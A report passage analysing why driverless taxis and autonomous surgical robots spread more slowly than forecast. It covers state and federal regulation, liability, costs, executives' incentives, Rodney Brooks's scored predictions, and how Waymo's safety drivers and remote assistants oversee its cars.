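No federal standard yet sets how well driving software must drive. In September 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* promised the first such standards. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the strategy creates no binding obligations. In July Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had asked Congress for the power to override differing state laws through a voluntary pilot programme.

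Congress has discussed a national law on automated driving for nearly a decade. Earlier versions of the SELF DRIVE Act failed in 2017 and 2021, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*. The 2026 version would stop states from prohibiting automated driving systems, but House leaders left it out of their transportation bill, the BUILD America 250 Act. A House committee approved that bill 62 to 2 in May, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles*, whose headline wrongly describes this as a vote of the whole House. The bill's rules on automated driving cover only commercial vehicles, mainly trucks. Over the summer, the Eno Center thought a law for passenger cars was unlikely in the current session.

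The truck provisions would also leave the liability rules unchanged. The maker of a Level 4 or 5 truck would take on the duties of a human driver, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, but juries would still decide who pays after a crash.

### Did state law delay the first services?

State rules differ enough to test the regulatory explanation. If permission was the main obstacle, states that gave it early should have had driverless taxis years before California, which has one of the strictest permit systems. The table compares the dates of state laws and orders with the dates of the first services.

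| State | When the rules allowed a car with nobody in it | First driverless taxi rides | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | June 2017 | September 2025 (Zoox, Las Vegas) | About eight years |
| Texas | September 2017 | December 2022 (Cruise, Austin) | About five years |
| Arizona | March 2018, by governor's order | October 2020 (Waymo, open to the public) | Two and a half years |
| California | April 2018, for testing with a permit | February 2022 (Cruise, free; paid from June) | Nearly four years |
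| Florida | July 2019 | January 2026 (Waymo, Miami) | Six and a half years |

Arizona had a driverless taxi service only about 16 months before California. California was ahead of Texas, Nevada and Florida, although all three required much less of the companies. Texas and Florida together have more than 50 million people, so a company with finished software would have had a huge market without dealing with California. Nobody started a driverless taxi service in Texas in the first five years after the state opened its roads.

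Arizona's lead isn't clear evidence for the legal explanation either. Waymo might well have chosen Phoenix for its easy driving conditions even under stricter rules. The state's lenient attitude and its governor's welcome did attract test cars, but they couldn't make the cars ready to drive without a human. Uber moved its test cars there from San Francisco in December 2016 rather than apply for a $150 California testing permit.

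California's rules did cause some delay. Waymo was giving driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 but could not charge the public for them until August 2023, when a state commission voted to allow it. That cost the company months of revenue in one city, but the delay explains only a small part of the gap between the forecasts and what happened.

The comparison is weak evidence about liability, because an injured person can sue in all of these states. Waymo, Mercedes and eventually Tesla accepted the risk, which is evidence against the liability explanation.

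### Regulation of surgical robots

Surgical robots need the FDA's permission before they go on sale, so in this respect the rules are stricter than for cars. Most robots use a route called 510(k), in which the maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. This often doesn't require a trial in patients. If there is no earlier device to compare it with and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route instead. High-risk devices need full premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials showing that the device itself is safe and effective.

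A robot that sewed bowel by itself would have no obvious predecessor. In 2017, Yang and colleagues expected that more autonomous robots might need full approval, which takes longer and costs far more. Sedasys, which adjusted doses itself, went through full approval.

Autonomous surgical robots also raised the question of who would regulate them. The FDA regulates devices, but the states license doctors and regulate the practice of medicine. A robot that decided what to remove and then removed it would arguably be practising medicine. It is unclear whether FDA review of the robot as a device would be enough, or whether the robot would also need something like a surgeon's licence.

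So far these worries concern robots that nobody has tried to sell. STAR and SRT-H have not reached patients, so the FDA has not had the chance to refuse them. It has let simpler autonomous robots through by less demanding routes. ARTAS, the hair-transplant robot, and TSolution One, which mills bone, used 510(k), and AquaBeam used De Novo after a randomised trial in 181 men. A company with a promising robot could afford a trial that modest.

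Full approval even gives makers a legal advantage. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have full premarket approval. Devices cleared through 510(k) have much less protection. An autonomous robot with full approval could therefore be harder to sue over than a da Vinci, the opposite of what we would expect from the liability explanation. Congress or the courts could change this if such robots became common.

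Keeping a surgeon in control doesn't remove the maker's legal risk either. In 2017 Washington State's Supreme Court ruled that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital that bought its robot, as well as the surgeon who used it, about the dangers.

The history of Robodoc, the predecessor of TSolution One, is the nearest surgical equivalent to the comparison between states. Robodoc milled the thigh bone for hip replacements. Surgeons in Germany began using it in 1994, but the FDA did not clear it until 2008. American regulation therefore delayed it by about 14 years compared with Germany, much longer than any state delayed driverless taxis. But German hospitals, which used Robodoc on thousands of patients, largely gave it up in the early 2000s after complaints and lawsuits over muscle damage. Because the lawsuits followed reported injuries, it is hard to separate the effect of liability from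 that of reliability.

### Do people demand perfection from machines?

People say they want machines to be much safer than humans. In a Chinese survey published in 2019 by Peng Liu and colleagues, respondents wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan reported similarly high demands among Americans in 2021, and traced them partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. To someone who believes this, a car slightly safer than the average driver sounds less safe than driving themselves.

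These demands could lead to more deaths. About 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves modelled what would happen if the country waited for nearly perfect driverless cars instead of allowing ones that were 10% safer than human drivers. In many of their scenarios, waiting led to hundreds of thousands more deaths over several decades.

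Their argument assumes we know the cars are 10% safer, but Kalra's own calculation of the test miles needed shows that this is very hard to establish. If the true figure is uncertain, asking for a wide safety margin is a sensible precaution, so only part of the public's demand is a double standard.

People don't always judge machines more harshly than humans, either. When Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) described crashes in which a person and a car shared control and both made mistakes, respondents blamed the person more. People may react differently when nobody is driving, but these results for supervised systems weaken the idea that the public won't tolerate machines' mistakes.

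Public distrust may eventually limit the market for self-driving cars, but it can't have limited Waymo's service, which has 4,000 cars. In a survey by the American Automobile Association in early 2025, 61% of drivers said they were afraid of self-driving cars and 13% said they would trust one. That 13% is about 30 million American drivers, many more than Waymo's fleet could carry.

Public tolerance could matter through politics. Cruise lost its California permits over one badly handled crash. But much of the organised opposition is about jobs, so even a perfectly safe vehicle would not end it. Union officials at a protest in Washington, D.C., in October 2026 said they weren't against the technology but wanted to protect people who drive for a living, according to FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*. The Teamsters sued California over its new rules for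 driverless trucks, arguing that the state had not properly analysed the economic and human costs.

### Where permission is the obstacle now

Permission matters more now than in 2018, because Waymo has software that can serve a new city but sometimes isn't allowed to operate there. The clearest example is Washington, D.C., where the law still requires a safety driver. Waymo has tested there for two years and had driven more than 300,000 miles by July 2026. The council is considering a bill that would allow driverless taxis by 2028, with a limit of 800 vehicles across all companies. A tax on the miles they drive would help pay for public transport and support for drivers. Charles Allen, the councilmember behind the bill, sees an advantage in learning from the cities that went first. If Waymo's software can handle Washington's streets, and its record in 15 other areas suggests it probably can,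 the law will have delayed service by a few years.

A representative of Los Angeles International Airport said last year that the airport would admit Waymo's cars once its new passenger train opened, but after years of delays the train won't open before February 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times. In California the state issues the permits, so a city that objects has little power to stop the cars. Some officials in San Diego have asked the state for more control over where and when they operate.

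An old federal rule nearly amounted to a ban on driverless trucks. It requires warning devices on the road around a broken-down truck, and somebody has to get out and place them. In 2023, Aurora and Waymo's trucking division, which has since closed, asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The Biden administration refused, and they sued. Aurora won a limited waiver in October 2025, but must renew it every three months, and other companies must apply for their own, according to Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026). Reason is a libertarian magazine that generally opposes such rules, but its account of this one is convincing because the companies' own studies found that drivers reacted similarly to the beacons and the roadside devices. The BUILD America 250 Act would allow the beacons permanently.

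## Third explanation: forecasts ignored cost, adoption and incentives

The first two explanations assume that something held driverless cars and autonomous surgery back, but their pace may have been normal. New machines that are expensive and can kill people usually spread slowly, and the executives who promised driverless cars for 2020 may have misjudged how long this takes. If so, the main question is why the forecasts were wrong.

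### Four stages, each with its own pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world about as slowly as electricity did. They separate four stages that people often treat as one. Invention is the development of new methods, such as a better kind of neural network. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is one person's or one firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work.

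Electricity was in the last stage for decades. Productivity gains were hard to find for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners got little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around the production line.

The distinction fits the forecasts well. Brin, Baidu and GM predicted a product and were off by two or three years. Zimmer and Musk predicted diffusion and were off by a factor of hundreds or more. In surgery, robots that surgeons control are well into diffusion, while a robot that sews bowel by itself is not yet a product.

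### Why the learning took two decades

The four stages don't explain why the product itself took so long. To explain that, Narayanan and Kapoor compare driving with AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours.

Driving software improves in a similar loop. Better software can drive in more realistic conditions, which yields better data for improving the software again. But losing a game of chess harms no one, so AlphaZero could play as many games as its computers allowed. Driving software has to learn some things on real roads, where its mistakes can hurt people, so each round of driving can only be somewhat larger than the one before. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the need for safety stretched the process to more than two decades.

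The time a company needs to scale up driverless driving depends heavily on how much it can expand in each round, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company starts with 1,000 driverless miles, needs rounds of 100 million miles to encounter enough rare cases, and takes two years per round. If each round can safely be ten times as large as the last, the company gets there in five rounds, or ten years. If each can only be three times as large, it needs between ten and eleven rounds, or about 21 years. Expanding faster also risks a crash that ends the programme, as one did for Cruise.

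Tesla is hard to reconcile with this account. Its customers have driven billions of miles with its supervised driving system, and safety did little to limit how fast those miles grew because a driver was there to catch mistakes. If road miles were the main shortage, Tesla should have been the first to run driverless cars. Perhaps developers learn less from supervised miles because the driver takes over before anyone can see how the mistake would have ended. Or perhaps Tesla's decision to rely on cameras made the problem harder, in which case the loop explains only part of the delay.

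Narayanan and Kapoor also agree with the engineering explanation that the software wasn't reliable enough, and they add a reason why reliability had to come slowly. They disagree mainly with people who were surprised by the delay.

### Who gains from an early date

An executive who names an early date gets the benefits immediately. In the year after GM gave investors its 2019 launch date, SoftBank and Honda agreed to invest about $5 billion in Cruise. Tesla raised more than $2 billion within weeks of Musk's promise of a million robotaxis. An early date probably also helps with hiring, since engineers with a choice of employers would rather join one that seems about to succeed.

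Customers can also pay for technology that has only been promised. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that the prospect of renting out their cars as driverless taxis was "the carrot" that persuaded many Tesla buyers to pay in advance for the company's software.

The consequences of a wrong forecast come later and often fall on someone other than the forecaster. Ford expected its 2017 investment in Argo AI to bring Level 4 technology to market by 2021, according to Smart Cities Dive. Mark Fields, the chief executive who had promised the car, left Ford that May. Jim Farley, the second chief executive after Fields, closed the project and wrote off $2.7 billion. Eighteen months before the closure, Argo was still considering a stock-market listing, BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported.

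None of this proves that anybody lied. People who believe a hard problem is nearly solved are more likely to start a company to solve it, and investors are more likely to back them, so sincere optimists would make most of the forecasts. Not everyone with something to sell promised an early date, either. Pratt, for example, was cautious while running Toyota's research institute.

### Brooks's dated predictions

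Brooks is a useful comparison because he committed in advance to having his predictions scored. He used to direct the AI laboratory at MIT and co-founded iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions running to 2050, and he has scored them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022), he explained that he made them in response to hype, which had led people to believe, for example, that truck drivers' jobs were about to disappear.

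Brooks's method resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's. He thinks that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and changes to the whole economy move at different speeds, and that many forecasters confuse them. Most of his predictions take the form "no earlier than". The table lists the main ones about driverless cars.

| What Brooks predicted in 2018 | No earlier than | What had happened by early December 2026 |
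|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened one in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 |
| Such services in ten major US cities, with people driving the same cars at other times | 2025 | Waymo reached ten markets by March 2026, but without the dual use |
| A major city closes a sizeable area to parking and human drivers | 2027 (and by 2031) | No city has done so |
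| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo serves 15 metropolitan areas |
| A driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off, in a limited area of a major city | 2032 | Waymo had one in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Neither place has a service |

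Brooks's clearest error is on the San Francisco service, which he acknowledges came eight years earlier than he had said. That is a bigger miss than Brin's, Baidu's or GM's. He softens it by appealing to what he calls "hemming and hawing", meaning achievements that look like what he predicted but need human help that the public doesn't see. He argues that Waymo's cars fall short of Level 4 because remote staff sometimes advise them. But SAE International's standard allows remote assistance at Level 4, so Brooks is applying a stricter test than the industry's. His first prediction also looks slightly too pessimistic, unless he can exclude the Phoenix service because it was suburban or had remote staff.

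Brooks has also misjudged Tesla. On 1 January 2026 he wrote of its taxi operation, "They are not on a path to becoming a real service". By December, Tesla was giving driverless rides in Texas. He had been right about Tesla before, when his 2019 post *AGI Has Been Delayed* predicted that on the last day of 2020 no Tesla taxis would be carrying paying members of the public on ordinary streets without a safety driver.

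Brooks was too hopeful in other cases. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a post from the summer of 2026, he says his prediction that a city would clear out human drivers by 2031 is in "grave danger", because he knows of no city that has considered it, except perhaps Singapore. He also declared the 50-city prediction safe eighteen months early, reasoning that a company going from five cities to ten in 2026 could not reach fifty in 2027. To be fair to Waymo, he relaxed his rule so that services with remote staff would count. Waymo has since reached 15 areas, and a strict count would be higher, because suburbs such as Mesa and Chandler are among the hundred biggest cities. Fifty by the end of 2027 still looks very unlikely.

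Brooks's good record is weaker evidence than it seems. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is right if the thing happens in 2028, in 2090 or never, so anyone who made such predictions would have scored well in a period when most things ran late. Executives promised things by a certain date, so delays could only make them wrong. Brooks keeps a list of twenty of these executive promises, most of them from 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by January 2026, and he counts none of those as fulfilled even now, though this is partly because of his strict view of remote staff.

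One of Urmson's forecasts now looks like the best from 2019, when he was running his own company, Aurora. In interviews that a reader quoted beneath Brooks's post, he expected small deployments within five years and then a gradual spread over 30 to 50 years. He was right about the small deployments, but he also expected tens of thousands of vehicles in those five years, which was far too many. Aurora had raised more than $500 million that February, so a company could attract money without promising that everything would change at once.

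### What a driverless taxi costs

Forecasters mostly assumed that removing the driver's wage would make driverless cars cheap. But the cars cost more than ordinary ones, and someone still has to do the driver's other tasks.

The sensors used to be the main expense. A single roof-mounted lidar cost about $75,000 in the early years, and Waymo said in 2017 that building its own had cut this by 90%. In 2021 its chief executive compared the price of a fully equipped car to that of a mid-range Mercedes S-Class, which costs well over $100,000.

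Suppose a driverless taxi costs $150,000, an ordinary car costs $30,000, and both last five years. At 18 rides a day, about what Waymo's cars average, each car gives 32,850 rides, so the driverless one costs an extra $3.65 per ride. A human driver who earns $20 an hour and completes two rides an hour costs $10 per ride. That leaves a little over $6 per ride to pay for everything else. If the driverless car gives only nine rides a day, its extra cost doubles to $7.30 and less than $3 remains. These figures are rough, but they show why it matters that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a rider.

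The money left over has to pay for depots and for mapping, which a company must do in each new city before it earns anything there. In Nashville, Waymo pays Lyft a fee for every available car that Lyft maintains, charges and cleans, and Lyft opened an 80,000-square-foot depot for this work in October, according to Sriram's *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*. A human Lyft driver does most of this work alone. Brooks reports that Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 to close a car door left open, which is probably more than it earned from the ride.

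Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether driverless taxis make a profit, and he repeats a belief that remote staff step in every few miles. Waymo's California filing for the summer implies about one remote assistance session every 200 miles, though it may leave out some brief requests. At four sessions per hundred rides, five minutes per session and $30 an hour, remote assistance would cost about ten cents a ride. The true cost is higher because Waymo has to employ enough staff to handle peak demand. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, its cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent more requests than staff could answer promptly, and some waiting cars blocked junctions. Even so, remote staff are probably a smaller expense than cars and depots.

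The largest cost is development. Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, reports Waymo's results only as part of Other Bets, the division that holds its smaller businesses. Between July and September 2026, Other Bets took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion, or $5.50 for every dollar of revenue, according to Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) adds that revenue grew 8% in a year while the loss grew from $1.43 billion. The division also includes an internet business and others, so not all of the loss is Waymo's. If Waymo cleared $5 on every ride, it would need about 410 million more rides a quarter to cover a loss of that size, roughly sixty times as many as it gives now.

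### Why Argo and Cruise lost their funding and Waymo did not

Farley gave most of the cost explanation when he told investors why Ford had stopped funding Argo. Companies had invested more than $100 billion in Level 4 driving, he said, "and yet no one has defined a profitable business model at scale". Wessling (2022), in *Ford CEO gives insight into Argo AI’s shutdown*, also quotes his list of what was missing, which included cheap and reliable sensors, software that wouldn't drain an electric car's battery, and networks that could drive more safely than a person in a complicated city. The last item concerns reliability, so Ford's decision supports the reliability explanation as well as the cost one.

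GM (2024) said it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business because of the time and money needed to expand it, and because of growing competition. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* reported that Cruise had lost over $10 billion since 2016 on less than $500 million of revenue. RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024) reported that Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told analysts that deploying, maintaining and growing such a business took "quite a bit of capital". But GM had accepted those losses for years, and it stopped fourteen months after Cruise's crash and the loss of its permits. The crash had made the business more expensive and less likely to succeed.

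Both carmakers could also sell less automated systems. Ford moved its money to Level 2 and Level 3 systems, and GM to Super Cruise, which it already offered on more than 20 models. Supervised systems are a much better business in the short run, because the customer buys the car, keeps it clean and supervises the software without pay.

Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion. It had provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times the previous year's total, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). Argo had no comparable ridership. Waymo also had a richer and more patient owner, Alphabet, which made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after absorbing the loss from Other Bets, the segment that includes Waymo. In October Waymo also borrowed $5 billion, its first loan.

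The valuation is about 360 times Waymo's annual revenue, which Brooks puts at $350 million at the end of 2025, so investors are paying almost entirely for growth they expect later. The old incentive to sound optimistic therefore remains. When it announced the money, Waymo said it was "laying the groundwork" for service in more than 20 additional cities in 2026, including London and Tokyo. That wording is vaguer than Ford's date and so harder to get wrong. Waymo has added nine cities, all of them American.

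### Why autonomy saves hospitals so little

A taxi company that removes the driver saves a wage on every trip, but a hospital that buys an autonomous robot saves almost nothing if a surgeon must still stand beside it. The hospital also still pays for the anaesthetist, the nurses and the room. Sedasys, a sedation machine, had the same problem because it needed a professional close by.

A slow robot costs the hospital more. By a commonly cited estimate, an operating room in California costs about $37 a minute. STAR took 36 minutes longer than the surgeon to join a pig's bowel, which would add roughly $1,300 to the cost of the operation. Autonomy could save money if one surgeon could oversee several operations at once, or if the robot worked faster or caused fewer complications. Nobody has shown any of these for soft tissue in patients.

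Surgeon-controlled robots are already expensive. Intuitive's revenue was about $10.1 billion in 2025, or roughly $3,000 for each da Vinci operation, though part of that came from its lung-biopsy robot. Instruments and accessories, many of which hospitals must replace after a set number of uses, accounted for $6 billion of the total. Intuitive (2026) reported that revenue rose another 19% in the second quarter of 2026, helped by hospitals leasing robots rather than buying them. Because Intuitive earns money on every operation, it has an incentive to increase the number of operations, and surgeons are already performing more.

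Cost alone doesn't explain the spread of da Vinci. Tustumi and colleagues note that robots cost more than ordinary keyhole equipment to buy, maintain, supply and train people for, yet hospitals in rich countries bought thousands without clear evidence that patients did better. Surgeons liked the robots, and hospitals probably hoped to attract patients with them. In poorer countries cost does keep robots out, along with narrow doors, small operating rooms and weak power supplies. Cost seems to matter less than whether the people who choose a machine benefit from it. Surgeons usually have a lot of influence over which robots a hospital buys, and they have little reason to choose one that does their job.

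### Could a slow start end quickly?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, but Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold in the 22 months to March 2026. Brooks was astonished that SpaceX had increased Falcon 9 launches by 38% a year for eight years, a rate he considered very high for any complex technology. At that rate, tenfold growth takes about seven years. A forecast extrapolated from Waymo's first four years in Phoenix would have been far too low.

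The growth has since slowed, with the total reported in November little higher than in March. Even if Waymo resumed growing tenfold every 22 months, it would not reach 50 million rides a week until the middle of 2030, which would still be less than 1% of American trips. A company can grow very fast for years and still need decades to change how a country travels. Michael Brous, Lyft's finance chief, told Reuters that robotaxis would take "a long time" to reach a meaningful scale, although Lyft still depends on human drivers and so has some interest in saying this.

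The claim of a "normal pace" is also hard to refute, because technologies have spread at very different speeds. Uber gave its billionth ride in 2015, about five years after opening in San Francisco, while Waymo had given just over 20 million by February 2026. Uber needed only an app, because its drivers already had cars and knew how to drive.

### How much driving tells us about other AI

A company can release most AI products to millions of people overnight, like Uber's app and unlike Waymo's cars. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption still depends on "software use, not availability", because people need time to change how they work. They cite a study which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, which produces text and images, by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

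Those figures are more than two years old, and they support the opposing view more than Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Half a percent of all working hours, reached within two years of the first mass-market product, is about seventy times Waymo's share of American trips six years after it opened to the public. Hours and trips are different measures, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain it.

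Their account of the learning loop implies that the lesson does not apply everywhere. Progress on driverless cars was slow because mistakes could kill people and engineers could not simulate the world well enough to avoid real roads. Both conditions also hold in surgery and much of medicine, but neither holds where a program can easily check its own answers, as in chess.

Developers can also release dangerous software without going through the loop. The health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

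## The case that human oversight kept people safe

Driving software improves by encountering situations it handles badly, so on public roads someone has to keep its errors from hurting people. The case for human oversight is that safety drivers did this while the software learned, and companies removed them in stages as evidence grew that the cars could drive without them. Surgeons also caught the mistakes of surgical robots, and they still have to supervise them.

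Supervision sometimes failed, as when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. But the argument for oversight holds if supervised machines did less harm than the same machines would have done alone, and Waymo has published enough about its Arizona tests to estimate the difference roughly.

### Removing the safety driver in stages

At the start of testing, a safety driver sits behind the wheel and can override the software at any moment. The company then moves the employee out of the driver's seat. Waymo had an employee in the back when it first sent out cars with no one in the driver's seat, around Phoenix in 2017, and Tesla put one in the front passenger seat in Austin in 2025. An employee in that position can usually make the car stop but can't steer it around a hazard. After that, the car drives empty or carries only the company's staff.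 Members of the public ride last, often by invitation at first, before anyone can book and pay for a ride.

With this order, employees take the early risks inside the car and customers take the later ones. Pedestrians and other drivers share the risk from the first day without being asked.

Waymo still follows the sequence in each new city and with each new model of car. In July 2026 it announced that it would soon take the safety drivers out of its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, with only employees riding at first. It had just begun testing a Hyundai model with safety drivers on board. In Houston and Dallas it carried invited riders from February and opened to everyone in August. By then about a quarter of a million people had ridden in the two cities.

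Waymo was slower to remove its safety drivers the first time. In 2019 its cars drove 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in the Phoenix suburbs, and from January 2019 to September 2020 they drove 65,000 miles there without them. That is about 94 miles with a safety driver for each mile without one. In early 2020 only 5% to 10% of its 1,000 to 2,000 weekly rides had no safety driver.

### What Waymo's safety drivers prevented

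A disengagement happens when a car's automated driving mode switches off, typically because the safety driver has taken the wheel. For years California required companies testing there to report disengagements, and journalists ranked the companies by these counts. The state counted only certain safety-related disengagements, while Waymo's own definition covers all disengagements.

A count of human takeovers is weak evidence about safety unless we know what the software would have done without them. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), who all worked for Waymo, tried to work this out for the 6.1 million Arizona miles.

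For each disengagement, the team simulated what the software would have done over the next few seconds if the driver had not intervened, starting from the car's position and speed at that moment and using the recorded sensor data. They ran the version that was in the car at the time, because newer versions had already been developed using the same events. They then checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with any other road user's recorded path.

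An overlap in the replay did not prove that the vehicles would have collided, because other people might have reacted to what the software did. For example, the software might slow for a pedestrian who does not intend to cross, and the safety driver might override it and keep going. The driver behind never has to brake, so in the replay, where the Waymo slows, that car hits it. In such cases the team replaced the recorded driver with a model of how people brake and swerve, and counted a contact only if the vehicles still touched.

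Waymo's cars touched another vehicle or person 20 times, including once with nobody at the wheel. Safety drivers avoided another 27 contacts that occurred in simulations of the software driving alone. In two of the 20 real contacts, the safety driver made the impact milder, so the table lists those two under simulation, at the severity the software alone would have produced.

| Severity of the contact | Happened | Simulated without the safety driver |
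|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Some chance of injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Airbag in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Excluding the collision in the driverless car, safety drivers prevented or softened 13 of the 16 contacts that carried a real chance of injury. In one, a tractor-trailer failed to stop at a stop sign, and the software alone would have slowed the Waymo from 44 to 31 miles per hour before the collision. Safety drivers could have done little about most of the 18 contacts that did happen, because in 14 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

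This is the best evidence that safety drivers prevented harm, but it rests on Waymo's models. In one simulated crash, a car was coming the wrong way late at night. The team assumed that its driver was drunk or exhausted and would not have swerved, and a different assumption would have meant no crash. Schwall and colleagues accept that such simulations are not definitive. They also expected none of the 47 contacts to cause severe injuries, so the study is evidence that safety drivers prevented minor crashes, but not that they saved lives.

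The study also explains why raw disengagement counts are misleading. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in simulation. Since the 27 simulated contacts were less than 0.1% of the total, there were more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. Yet a safety driver prevented a contact only about once every 226,000 miles. Ranking companies by disengagements therefore mostly measures how cautious their safety drivers are and how hard their streets are to drive. A company could improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which would make testing more dangerous. The counts also leave out the times when a driver should have stepped in and didn't.

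### How remote assistance works

Once a vehicle has no safety driver, remote assistance is the main human oversight left. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies to describe their remote assistance, and most gave similar answers. Aurora (2026) told him that its staff advise its driverless trucks but cannot drive them, and that if nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

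Nobody watches Waymo's cars continuously. A car asks a human assistant for help when it meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, and may ask even when it could confidently proceed. Software sends the request to an available assistant who has passed a test for that kind of question. After answering, the assistant returns to a pool to wait for a request from any other car.

Some questions for the human assistant are simple, such as whether the car is clean. In harder cases, the assistant suggests a path around an obstacle. The car keeps control throughout, and Waymo says it resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers. When an answer arrives, the software checks it against the sensor data and can reject it or wait. In one example from Waymo, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

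If a Waymo car stops in a lane of a fast road, specially trained staff can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. This is the closest Waymo comes to remote driving, and by February nobody had used it outside training. Tesla goes further and lets its staff drive the car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour, if the software grants access.

Waymo says its remote assistants answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time they need to look and respond. The signal takes about 150 milliseconds each way from its American centres and 250 from the Philippines, where about half the assistants work. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, treats the longer delay as a danger and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. But that research was about steering a car from a distance.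 An extra tenth of a second matters little when the assistant takes several seconds to answer and the car does its own braking.

The senator's staff have a better objection in a case that the National Transportation Safety Board investigated. A Waymo car relied on wrong information from a human assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. Every company had told Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but in this case the software followed it.

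An outsider also can't easily tell how much the assistants contribute. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin describes a January 2026 ride in which his Waymo stopped behind a construction dumpster and stayed there through a green light. The car began to move just before an assistant's voice came on, and he still doesn't know whether the car or the assistant solved the problem.

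### How many assistants a fleet needs

The number of assistants a fleet keeps busy equals the number of cars on the road, times the requests per car per hour, times the minutes each request takes, divided by 60.

In November 2023, just after California suspended its permits, Cruise said that staff were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time, with a request every four or five miles, and that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At 4%, 20 cars would keep one assistant busy 80% of the time, leaving little spare capacity if the cars needed more help than usual.

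Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time in February, for 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles a week (Waymo, 2026). That is one for every 43 cars, although some of the cars would have been parked. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars request help, and Waymo called the rate a trade secret. Its California filing reports one session every 200 miles. At that rate, the fleet would have sent about 120 requests an hour in February, fewer than two for each assistant. That would not require 70 people, even allowing for busy periods, so the filing probably leaves out many requests, such as those the car resolves before anyone replies.

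The table uses invented rates because the true ones are secret. It compares an ordinary evening with one when the traffic lights fail in part of one city.

| | Cars on the road | Requests per car per hour | Minutes per request | Assistants kept busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening, all cities | 1,500 | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| Power cut, cars among dark lights | 500 | 4 | 2 | 67 |
| Power cut, all other cars | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

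On the ordinary evening, 70 assistants are more than enough, and cars wait only seconds for help. During the power cut the fleet needs about 83, although two-thirds of its cars are driving normally. With 16% fewer assistants than it needs, the fleet builds up 800 minutes of unanswered work an hour. Shared among 70 people, that backlog means a car joining the queue after an hour waits more than 11 minutes. A real queue would grow a little more slowly, because a car that is already waiting sends no new requests, but the wait would still reach minutes.

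Staffing remote support for average demand doesn't work, because one event can leave hundreds of cars needing the same help at once. A safety driver is responsible for only one car and so can't be overwhelmed in this way.

### The San Francisco blackout

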